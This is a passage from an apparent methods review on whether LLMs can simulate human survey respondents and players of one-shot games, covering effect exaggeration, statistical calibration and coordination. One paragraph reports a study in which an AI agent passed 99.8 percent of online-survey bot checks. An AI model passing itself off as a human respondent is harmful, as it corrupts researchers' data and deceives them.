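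Cui and co-authors also found that, depending on the model, LLMs produced statistically significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in humans. If a single model had both this rate and the 81 percent success rate, it would produce significant results about equally often whether or not the human studies had, so a significant simulated result would be no evidence that the effect exists. The two figures may come from different models, and some of the human studies were probably too small to detect a real effect. Even so, researchers should not treat a significant result from a simulation like one from an experiment.

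The simulated effects are usually too large as well. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran with both people and twins, the median effect was 8.2 times too large for twins built from demographics and 4.9 times too large for twins built from interviews and surveys. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so someone who used the better twins to plan a study could recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. The twins ranked the effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.92, but there were only five effects to rank. In the one experiment where people showed no significant effect, the twins built from demographics showed a significant positive effect, and the twins built from surveys showed a significant negative one.

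Ranking is still useful. A researcher with 40 possible messages about water conservation and money to test five could reasonably use a simulation to choose the five, but should not use it to conclude that a message will persuade enough people to get a voluntary restriction past its tipping point, because that depends on the size of the effect.

### Errors that keep coming back

Several of these failures arise because simulated people vary too little. This is partly because the best prediction for someone about whom little is known is the average for similar people, and averages vary less than people do. Ordinary statistical models have the same problem. In the Taiwanese study, the spread of the best LLM's answers was 84 percent of the human spread, and the statistical model's was 72 percent. Low variation also exaggerates experimental effects, since researchers normally measure an effect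 relative to the spread of answers. But it can account for only some of the exaggeration. Park's twins built from demographics had 70 percent of the human spread on the GSS, which would make effects look about 1.4 times too large, not 8.2 times.

A slightly too narrow spread is a minor flaw in an opinion poll, but it can eliminate the predicted riot in Granovetter's bell-curve example. Park's best-informed twins had 87 percent of the human spread on survey questions. If a simulation narrowed the thresholds by the same proportion, a standard deviation of 13 would become 11.3, and Granovetter's formula would predict about two rioters instead of nearly 100. Any narrowing of more than about 6 percent would prevent the predicted riot. No one has shown that LLMs narrow thresholds as much as attitudes, but nothing in the evidence suggests that they reproduce thresholds accurately either.

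Stereotyping is the second recurring error. Park and colleagues compared their twins with a simulation that had no information about the person. Twins built from demographics agreed with this generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the actual person 61 percent of the time. When the interview and survey answers were added, the twins agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent. Shor and colleagues found that LLMs relied heavily on party when predicting policy opinions. They also conclude that LLMs are bad at predicting the opinions of rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 only partly support this. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 30 for Republicans in general, although the model seems to have been wrong more often about which side most Black Republicans took.

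The direction of the error can also depend on the method. Shor's draft describes simulated partisans as too extreme, whereas Morris and colleagues found that their simulation pulled both parties towards an even split. One likely reason is that Shor and colleagues asked for a single answer, while Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities. A model that gives a 70 percent probability that a Republican opposes a policy will answer "oppose" for every such Republican if it has to choose.

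Simulated answers also depend on how the prompt is written. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 different orders. Depending on the order, support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent. On each of the 30 questions, the range was at least about 6 percentage points. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may vary less. But in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) checked nine LLMs for logical consistency and for agreement with what people who know the subject would expect, and none passed both checks, even after extra training. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most plausible results can easily end up with answers that reflect their own expectations.

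### Whether newer models change the picture

Simulated respondents match real people more closely mostly when the model has better information about each person. With Claude Opus 5.5, adding interviews and survey answers closed about half of the gap between twins built from demographics and real people on seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured. An open model that they trained on other participants' interviews and answers did better still, with 75.2 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, compared with 62.2 percent when it was trained with only demographics. Most of the improvement therefore came from the interviews and surveys.

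A newer model without that information is not reliably better. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on American data from the World Values Survey and found that adding a persona brought no clear overall improvement and often made the answers worse. Morris and colleagues found that neither newer models nor live news reliably helped. Given demographics alone, Opus 5.5 produced answers that varied too little, a problem the older GPT-4o hardly had.

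The eighth distortion, the one closest to coordination, did not improve at all. Park's participants also played five economic games for real money, including a public goods game. The twins' choices were too close to the most profitable ones, and more information about a person did not help. None of the Opus 5.5 twins predicted individual choices better than the average choice would have. A two-hour conversation about someone's life apparently reveals a lot about their politics but little about what they will do when cooperation costs them money.

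### Beliefs about what other people think

Almost everything so far concerns what people themselves think. In a coordination problem, people also act on second-order beliefs (beliefs about what others think or will do). These beliefs may be wrong even when everyone is honest with the researcher. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. Few studies test whether LLMs can simulate second-order beliefs.

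The largest study is *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026). A survey in 125 countries had asked about 130,000 people whether they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, and what share of people in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69 percent were willing, but people guessed that only 43 percent were. Many people contribute to a common cause only if they think others will, which researchers call conditional cooperation, so underestimating others' willingness this much could by itself reduce contributions.

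Powdthavee and Geiger asked four LLMs to estimate the average guess in each country. The prompt included facts about the country and, in the full version, the share of people who were actually willing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 points and Llama 4 Maverick by 5 to 7, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by 13 to 15. Given only the country's name, Claude was off by 7.6 points. So at least some models can estimate roughly how much people underestimate each other's willingness.

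Claude was about as accurate as an ordinary regression fitted to four fifths of the countries, which was off by 4.8 points on the rest. The best predictor by far was the share of people actually willing, but measuring that requires a survey, which could also ask about expectations by adding one question. The models also did worse in poorer and less connected countries, where surveys are scarce and a substitute would be most valuable.

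Contamination is also possible, because the survey results came out in early 2024 and three of the four models have training data that ends later. Powdthavee and Geiger argue against it by pointing out that Gemini, which had the most recent data, did worst, and that removing the willingness figure made predictions less accurate. This is reasonable evidence, but when they gave Claude false willingness figures, high for countries where willingness was low and low where it was high, its error rose by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. If Claude had based its predictions mainly on those figures, its error should have risen much more. It may have relied on information about the countries from its training, which does not necessarily mean it had memorized the survey.

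The models also predicted national averages, and the average expectation doesn't determine how many people contribute any more than the average threshold does. If each person needs to expect 50 percent of people to contribute before doing so, and everyone expects 43 percent, nobody contributes. If half the population expects 20 percent and the other half expects 66, the average is still 43, but half of them contribute, and some of the others may then follow.

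*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated individuals instead. It reconstructed studies published by Prentice and Miller in 1993, in which students thought that other students were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. The method prompts an LLM first to turn a participant's profile into personality scores, then to infer how someone with those scores would react to the situation, and finally to produce the answers. With four LLMs, this came closer to the human results than giving the model a profile and asking directly. The prompts did not contain the original findings, but these are famous, so they were very probably in the LLMs' training data. A convincing test would need a case of pluralistic ignorance that nobody had yet written about.

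*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of what Democrats and Republicans think the other side thinks of them. It was chosen as a favorable case because a person's party, which is in the twin's data, bears directly on the answer. Across this study and 12 others, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Combining twins with a human sample can correct a wrong average, but it cannot supply the missing information about individuals, and a threshold model depends most on the unusual ones.

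### Willingness to act if others do

Evidence on conditional cooperation is just as thin. None of these studies compares the thresholds, in Granovetter's sense, that simulated respondents report with those that real people report. The closest evidence comes from simulated play in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which compares LLM agents with people in a cooperation experiment on a network. The agents responded to their neighbors' cooperation to some extent, but they followed different rules from people, and their willingness to cooperate usually varied too little. Adding some agents that acted at random did not correct the rules.

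Simulated groups have done better at discussion. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recreated three foreign policy experiments in which people decided alone, as a group of equals, or as a leader with advisers. One experiment tested whether people judge the same proposal more harshly when it comes from an adversary. For the two kinds of group, the simulated effects had the same direction as the human effects in five of six comparisons.

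These experiments are a weak test of whether LLMs can simulate what happens between people. In the original human studies, discussion did not significantly change the biases that individuals already had. A simulation that ignored the discussion and added up the members' separate opinions could therefore have scored about as well. A harder test would use a case where discussion changes the outcome, as when hesitant people discover that each of them was waiting for the others.

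## Correcting simulated answers with human data

Simulated answers contain errors, so a researcher who wants to use them must either show that the errors do not matter for the question at hand or correct them with statistical calibration. Calibration means asking a smaller number of real people the same question, measuring how far off the simulated answers are, and adjusting for the difference. It works well for averages but is less helpful for predicting what a group will do.

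### When simulated answers can stand in for human ones

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives two conditions for replacing human answers with an LLM's. The first is no training leakage, which means that the model must not have been trained on the material used to test it. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore any information from after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330.

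A researcher can avoid leakage by testing a model on confidential documents, or on material that appeared after the developer released a fixed version of the model. If the possible questions form a defined set, testing on a random sample of them also works. Hullman and colleagues point out that the largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best, usually lack documented training data.

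The second condition is that the model's errors do not change the quantity being estimated. The errors must cancel out across the population when estimating an average, and the average error must be the same in both groups when estimating a difference between them. The exaggerated effects in Park's simulated experiments suggest that this condition often fails. It is also hard to confirm without human answers, and Hullman and colleagues observe that a researcher who was already sure that it held would not need the simulation.

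### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether members of a farming cooperative are more willing than other farmers to share water in a drought. Let *Z* be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and let *Y* be 1 for a farmer who would share and 0 for one who would not. The difference between the groups is the slope of a regression of *Y* on *Z*, which equals Cov(*Z*, *Y*)/Var(*Z*). Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and Var, the variance, measures how much one quantity varies. A simulated answer is the human answer plus an error, so using simulated answers adds a bias to the slope:

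bias = Cov(*Z*, error) / Var(*Z*).

Suppose half the farmers are members and 50 percent of each group would really share. The simulation predicts 60 percent for members and 40 percent for the others, so the average errors are +0.1 and −0.1. The variance of *Z* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance is the average of *Z* × error, which is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, minus the product of the two averages, which is zero because the average error is zero. The bias is therefore 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The simulation gets the overall average right but produces a 20-point difference between groups that do not differ. With 100,000 simulated farmers, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would be just over one point wide and centered near 20 points instead of zero.

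Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for models that label documents, such as those that mark which social media posts contain hate speech. They created artificial data in which 90 percent of the labels were correct and ran a regression on the labels. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value 95 times in 100, but theirs did so only about 40 times. Hullman and colleagues put the bias in this kind of demonstration at roughly 30 percent. Because the data were artificial, the result shows what can happen at 90 percent accuracy, not what usually happens. But Park's best-informed twins matched people's answers only about three quarters of the time, so simulated respondents have more room for such errors.

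Ludwig and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They asked five models, with nine prompts each, whether financial headlines were good or bad news for a company, then related the answers to its share price. Changing only the model or the prompt could reverse the direction of the relationship.

### Measuring the error and removing it

The best-known form of calibration comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population would contribute to a common fund. The researcher has background characteristics for a large sample of *N* people and a small sample of *n* people, and an LLM simulates an answer for everyone. Only the people in the small sample also answer for themselves. The estimate is

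average simulated answer in the large sample + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the small sample.

If both samples come from the same population, the average simulated answer is the same in each, apart from chance. The formula adds this average once and subtracts it once, which leaves the average human answer, however bad the model is.

For example, suppose 70 percent of 10,000 simulated people contribute. In a sample of 100 real people, 60 contribute, but the model predicted that 68 would. The average gap is −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62 percent. The human sample alone would have given 60 percent. The corrected estimate is higher because the model predicted a lower rate for these 100 people than for the simulated population, which suggests that they are slightly less generous than the population.

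The method also makes contamination less of a concern. The model's training data can include descriptions of hundreds of public goods games, as long as it does not include the answers in the small sample. Newly collected answers meet this requirement. Old published data may not, and if the model has memorized them, it will make smaller errors on them than on other data, so the correction will be too small.

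Whether the simulated answers add anything depends on how well they predict individuals. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the variance of the estimate, which is lower when the estimate is more precise:

Var(simulated)/*N* + Var(human − simulated)/*n*.

With a very large simulated sample, the first term almost disappears. The human sample alone has a variance of Var(human)/*n*, so the method helps only if the gaps vary less than the human answers do. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, note that with poor predictions it can be less precise than ignoring the model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying every simulated answer by a weight *λ* between 0 and 1. The second term becomes

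[Var(human) − 2*λ* Cov(human, simulated) + *λ*² Var(simulated)] / *n*.

This is smallest when *λ* = Cov(human, simulated)/Var(simulated). Putting that value back in gives

(1 − *ρ*²) × Var(human)/*n*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated ones. So *n* people, with the help of a very large simulated sample, are worth *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) people without it.

| Correlation between human and simulated answers | What 100 people are worth |
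|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

A strong correlation between simulated and real answers would save most of the cost of a survey, but a weak one saves almost nothing. Most results so far are near the top of the table. Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of simulating answers to one question about diet and two about opinions, and used answers from 100 real people to correct them. Uncorrected, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method. Correcting them with a tuned weight on the simulated answers reduced the error to 3 to 5 percent. But the tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so these estimates came almost entirely from the 100 people. On average, adding the simulated answers helped as much as surveying one to seven more people, and the best single result was equivalent to 14 more. With the weight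 fixed at 1, the simulated answers made the estimates less accurate, equivalent to surveying only 57 to 68 people instead of 100.

Hullman and colleagues describe a larger study by Broska and co-authors, in which 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and 100,000 simulated ones were together worth at most as much as 11,275 human decisions alone. By the formula, this gain and the best one in Krsteski's study both correspond to a correlation of about 0.35. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a much larger gain, equivalent to nearly 50 percent more participants, which would require a correlation of almost 0.6.

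Better models should raise these correlations, but only up to a point, because people are inconsistent in their own answers and demographic profiles reveal little about them. Gligorić notes in *Valid Survey Response Simulations* that people with the same profile in the diet survey ate very differently.

Calibration protects against researchers choosing a prompt for its results, even when the gain in precision is small. Two prompts may give very different simulated answers, but after correction both estimate the same human quantity. Ludwig and colleagues tested this by drawing samples of 5,000 congressional bills and correcting the models' labels with human labels for 250 of them. The correction removed nearly all the bias, whichever model or prompt they used.

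### Where calibration stops working

The people in the small sample have to come from the population and setting the researcher wants to know about. Suppose a town is considering a new rule for sharing irrigation water, with fines that rise after each offense. Nobody lives under this rule yet, so the researcher cannot measure the gap between real and simulated behavior under it. The researcher could measure the gap under the old rule and assume it will stay the same, but calibration was meant to avoid that kind of assumption. A small experiment with the new rule would help, though the correction would apply to behavior in the experiment. In a blog post from May 2025, Hullman wrote that "for brand new scenarios we're stuck with heuristic approaches". Calibration therefore cannot validate forecasts about institutions that do not exist, which many people want from simulations more than anything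 else.

Calibration corrects the estimate but doesn't change the simulated people, so a researcher who puts them into a model of a crowd will still be using the same inaccurate simulated people. A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for a particular group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to separate groups in the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

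A researcher could instead correct the distribution of thresholds. Granovetter's *F*(*x*), the share of people with thresholds up to *x*, is an average of yes-or-no answers, so the researcher could calibrate it at each value of *x* and put the results into his formula. But the estimates would be too imprecise at the bottom of the scale. If 1 percent of people would act without waiting for anyone else, the standard error of that figure in a sample of 100 is also about 1 percentage point. A correlation of 0.35 between simulated and human answers would reduce that error by only 6 percent, so the researcher would still not know whether anyone would act first.

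The formulas also assume that observations are independent, which they are not when people influence one another. The tipping experiment by Andreoni and colleagues had 1,020 players but only 54 societies. When studying whether a society tips, *n* is 54, and a researcher who used 1,020 would report far too much certainty. Predictions also have to be better when the sample is small. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the tuned method beats human data alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.10 for 100 people, 0.14 for 54 societies and 0.41 for the eight worlds in a Music Lab experiment.

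The correlation that matters here is between the outcomes of real groups and those of their simulated counterparts, and sometimes it cannot be above zero. No forecast made beforehand could distinguish the Music Lab worlds from one another, so simulated worlds, even with a perfect model of each listener, would have added nothing to the eight real ones. Calibration helps more when groups differ in ways a researcher can measure beforehand, such as their payoffs.

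### When the human data are wrong

So far we have treated the human answers as the truth, but human studies have errors too. Hullman and colleagues complain that few comparisons of LLMs with people take this into account. Suppose a group of small studies each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A perfect simulation with a large sample would find the effect every time, so it would disagree with about half of the studies. Some of the apparent failures in simulated replications may have this cause.

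A newer worry is that LLMs may have written some of the answers collected as human data. Many studies recruit from online panels, whose members are paid to fill in questionnaires and can have an LLM do it for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself and passed 99.8 percent of the checks he measured. These included logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that a machine can answer but most people cannot, so a correct answer suggests a machine. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

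His experiment shows that such an agent can get through but does not measure how many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two follow-up papers overstate their case and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study, also with authors from Prolific, which found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating the data. An outside researcher called the study rigorous but said that the wider problem includes organized fraud by people, some of whom use LLMs. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports evidence of an international trade in survey-taking,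 in which answers that look like a bot's come from people with poor English who want the payment.

Careless human answers mostly add noise to the calibration and lower the correlation, although they can also shift the average. AI answers passed off as human are more dangerous because they may resemble the simulation being corrected. If a quarter of the "human" sample comes from a similar LLM, the measured gap between human and simulated answers will be only three quarters of the real one. In the example of the common fund, a real gap of 8 points would look like 6, and the estimate would be 2 points too high. The confidence interval would not reflect this error. Simulated respondents tested against the same panel would also seem more lifelike than they are.

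## First moves in one-shot games

Calibration requires answers from people who have faced the situation. When a game or rule is new, nobody has faced it yet, so each player's first move depends on a guess about what the others will do. These first moves are important because later players react to them. Researchers study them with one-shot games, which people play once without seeing anyone else's choice, so they have no chance to learn.

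### How many steps ahead players think

In the 11-20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Like a coordination problem, the game depends on working out what the other player will choose, but the players do not want to match.

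Level-k reasoning describes how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player asks for the obvious 20 shekels. A level-1 player expects the other player to ask for 20 and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 students.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
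| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by changing. In the equilibrium in the table, both players choose at random, and every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. Asking for 17, for example, brings 17 shekels plus a 15 percent chance of another 20. The students mostly asked for 17 or 18 instead. Against them, a request for 17 earned the most, 23 shekels on average, while a request for 19 earned 20.2.

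In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight LLMs play this game 1,000 times each. Most of them usually asked for 19 or 20, about two steps short of the typical student. The exception was GPT-3.5, which spread its requests more widely than the students did. In another version of the game, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. Students given this version asked for 19 much more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played exactly as before.

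Gao and colleagues tried to make the models answer more like people by changing the language, asking for step-by-step reasoning and supplying the demographic details of 143 Americans, but none of these reliably helped. When they added a few sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Giving two GPT models the original paper brought their answers closer to the students', though the difference was still significant. Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of human experiments, did not match the students. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the students' own answers did, and that is little evidence of how it would play a game for which no human answers exist.

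Some of the models misread the rules. Two Claude models treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel more. Memorization may also explain why LLMs looked better in earlier research. In the beauty contest game, where players try to guess a fraction of the group's average guess, LLMs had reasoned at least as deeply as people. Gao and colleagues found that the models could reproduce the instructions for that game 75 to 100 percent of the time, but almost never those for the 11-20 game. This is consistent with memorization but does not prove it, since the two games differ in other ways.

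All eight models date from early 2024 or before, but newer ones have not solved the problem. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used ten newer models to simulate participants in 12 published studies, four of them about strategic interaction. For those four, the estimated probability that the simulation and the human study agreed on an effect and its direction ranged from 0.19 to 0.65, depending on the model and how the participants were described. Adding life stories to the descriptions given to Gemini 3 Flash lowered this probability from 0.45 to 0.20, though it slightly raised the probability for studies of individual judgment. Most of the ten were smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest models may do better.

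In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, in games where players move in turn. The models matched people only when the prompt both explained the experiment's design and guided the models' reasoning. This raises the question of where that guidance should come from when nobody has yet seen people play the game.

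### Building agents from a theory

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, take the guidance from economic theory. They think demographic profiles fail in the 11-20 game because they don't give the model a method for reasoning about other players. They wrote ten prompts, most of them based on level-k reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-4o, then searched computationally for the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the students' requests. The quoted prompt got 47 percent of the weight, and one covering levels 0 to 5 got 34 percent. Most of the rest went to prompts for picking low numbers at random or taking the safe 20.

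The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the mismatch between simulated and human choices here. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the simulation gives less probability to what people chose. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of games, and its divergence from the human choices was 2.7. The fitted mixture reduced the divergence to 0.3.

A good fit to the data used for fitting proves little, as Manning and Horton show with ten deliberately silly agents. Each agent had a prompt of the form "You always pick 17", with one agent for each possible request, and the best mixture of them fitted the students perfectly. Manning and Horton therefore checked every mixture against two other versions of the game that Arad and Rubinstein had tested. One adds a bonus for requesting 20 when the other player requests 11. In the other, any request below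 20 pays 17, so undercutting further costs nothing. The level-k agents reduced the mismatch from 0.95 to 0.28 in one version and from 0.93 to 0.15 in the other, while the agents that always picked the same number did worse than plain GPT-4o in both. A set of agents based on historical figures, whose best mixture was 89 percent Julius Caesar, failed even on the original game.

Manning and Horton then tested the agents on four new games, in which players chose a number from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. They ran the agents first and then recruited about 1,000 people online. The mismatch between the level-k agents' choices and people's choices was 53 to 73 percent smaller than plain GPT-4o's. In two of the games, these agents also predicted people's choices better than the students' choices in the matching older game did. So human data from a very similar game can be a worse guide than a simulation,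 at least when the players come from a different population.

### A test on 883,320 games

The results from four games could still depend on which games the researchers chose, so Manning and Horton designed a larger test. They varied six features of a game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. The possible combinations produce 883,320 different games. In one, two players each choose a number from 5 to 14, receive that many points and get 10 more if their numbers match. This is a coordination problem in which any matching pair is an equilibrium. In other games, only one player can win the bonus.

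They drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people online, each of whom played one game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The agents were the same level-k mixture, which Manning and Horton had built months before the games existed.

Manning and Horton compared the agents with five alternatives. One was plain GPT-4o, another treated every option as equally likely, and a third predicted a single option picked at random. The fourth predicted equilibrium play. Most of the games had several symmetric equilibria (one had 10,051), so they chose among them using a standard procedure that favors equilibria that pay everyone more or are less risky. The last was the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k reasoning in which level-0 players choose at random and everyone else responds to a mixture of all the levels below. They set its average level to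 1.5, based on earlier research.

Each method's score depends on how much probability it gave to the number a person chose. Giving zero probability to a chosen number would make the score infinitely bad, so Manning and Horton mixed 20 percent random choice into every prediction except the cognitive hierarchy model's, which already contains some. The middle column below shows how many times more probability the level-k agents gave to people's choices, and the last column converts this into a typical probability for a game with ten options.

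| Method | Level-k agents' advantage | Probability given to a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k agents | | 12.2% |
| Every option equally likely | 1.22 | 10.0% |
| Selected equilibrium | 1.38 | 8.8% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 | 8.2% |
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| One option picked at random | 4.21 | 2.9% |

The agents beat all five alternatives, and the differences are statistically significant. The strongest alternative was treating every option as equally likely, and the agents' advantage over it is 22 percent, or about two percentage points in a game with ten options. Since that baseline also beat equilibrium and plain GPT-4o, beating those two was not much of an achievement. The measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which hurts any method that concentrates its predictions on one or two numbers. The cognitive hierarchy model might also have done better with a different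 average level.

The agents look better on a simpler measure, how often the option they rated most likely matched the person's choice. It matched 24 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for a random guess. That is a success for a method with no data on these games, though the top prediction was still wrong about three-quarters of the time.

### What random sampling guarantees

For each person's choice, Manning and Horton take the logarithm of the probability that the agents gave it and subtract the logarithm of the probability that the rival method gave it. They average these differences over the players in each game, then average over the games. Because they drew the games at random, the result estimates the average for all 883,320 games, and its confidence interval applies to the whole set.

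Each game counts as one observation, however many people play it. Having about three people play each of 1,490 games therefore gives far more information about the set than having 4,249 people play one game. The estimate would also still be right for the set if GPT-4o had memorized some of the games, because random sampling would on average pick memorized games in the same proportion as in the whole set.

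The guarantee covers only games that had a chance of selection. Games with three players, or in which players can talk first, had none, so the sample provides no statistical basis for claims about them. The agents may do well in such games, but that prediction would rest on the theory. The guarantee also concerns the average, so the agents could be badly wrong about any particular game. It applies to people like the participants, who were online workers with a 1 percent chance of receiving their points in dollars. An error in removing duplicates gave some kinds of game a different chance of selection than intended, so strictly the result holds for the actual chances, although the result varied little between kinds of game.

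Someone who wanted this sort of guarantee for a new irrigation rule would have to define a set of possible rules in advance, draw some at random and test them on real people. That is feasible for small games on a website, but much less so for towns.

### Focal points

Most of these games give players some reason to prefer one number to another, but the payoffs in a pure coordination game do not, so players have to rely on what stands out. Aharon and colleagues compared LLMs with people in such games, using 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and co-authors had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Participants had to pick an option, guess what a partner had picked, or coordinate with a partner, in which case both won if they chose the same option.

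The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen players made the same choice. If *n* people play and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, it is

sum over all options of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Suppose ten players split 8 to 2 between two options. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one player and then another. Both players chose the popular option in 8 × 7 = 56 of these draws, and both chose the other option in 2 × 1 = 2. The index is the share of draws in which the two players match, which is 58/90, or 0.64. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options, which gives 1.29 here. On this normalized index, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores the number of options.

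Aharon and colleagues first pooled the answers of seven models from three families (Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss). When told to coordinate, the pooled models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. These normalized scores show that models from a single family agree more easily. The last two columns use a "culture" prompt, explained below.

| Task | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, "culture" | Qwen, "culture" |
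|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models score high for picking because their answers vary too little, as they do in surveys, and not because of skill. People who are free to pick follow their own tastes, which differ, so they match less often. Given a reason to match, people also changed their behavior far more than the models did. Their Nottingham score rose from 1.20 to 2.18, while Llama's rose only from 2.21 to 2.50.

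Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning levels and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. The model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. This was a poor way to coordinate because the researchers kept shuffling the list.

The "culture" prompt did help. It told the models that they were from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that their partner was a person from the same city, and that they should choose what the two of them would like. With this prompt, even the pooled models matched or beat people's scores in both cities. It is hard to say which part of the prompt mattered, because it changed both the setting and the partner, which the standard prompt had described as another LLM.

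### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with people

The coordination index measures whether models agree with each other, which is what matters to someone building a team of AI agents. It does not measure whether models choose what people choose, which a researcher needs to know to predict people. If ten people all choose Florida and ten models all choose Ontario, both groups score perfectly, yet no person matches a model.

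When people in Nottingham were asked to coordinate on one of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada or Ontario, they favored Florida and had a normalized score of 2.88. Models told to choose the most distinctive option scored almost the same, 2.86, but mostly chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. In a list of prizes, people converged on "win money", while the same prompt led models to choose "win nothing". In a list of years, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

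The "culture" prompt brought models closer to people on some questions. The models nearly always chose Saturday night, as people did. But with high reasoning, GPT-oss often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, had won the league that year.

Aharon and colleagues also tested mixed groups by pooling people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. With the standard prompt, the coordination score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam than for people alone, and 0.87 lower in Nottingham, where it fell to about 1.3. In an evenly mixed group, half the pairs are two people or two models, and these pairs match at least about as often as random choosers would. For the overall score to fall that far, person-model pairs must have matched no more often than random choosers. The "culture" prompt reduced the loss to 0.09 in Amsterdam but only to 0.49 in Nottingham. The prompt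 was therefore better at getting models to agree with each other than with people from Nottingham.

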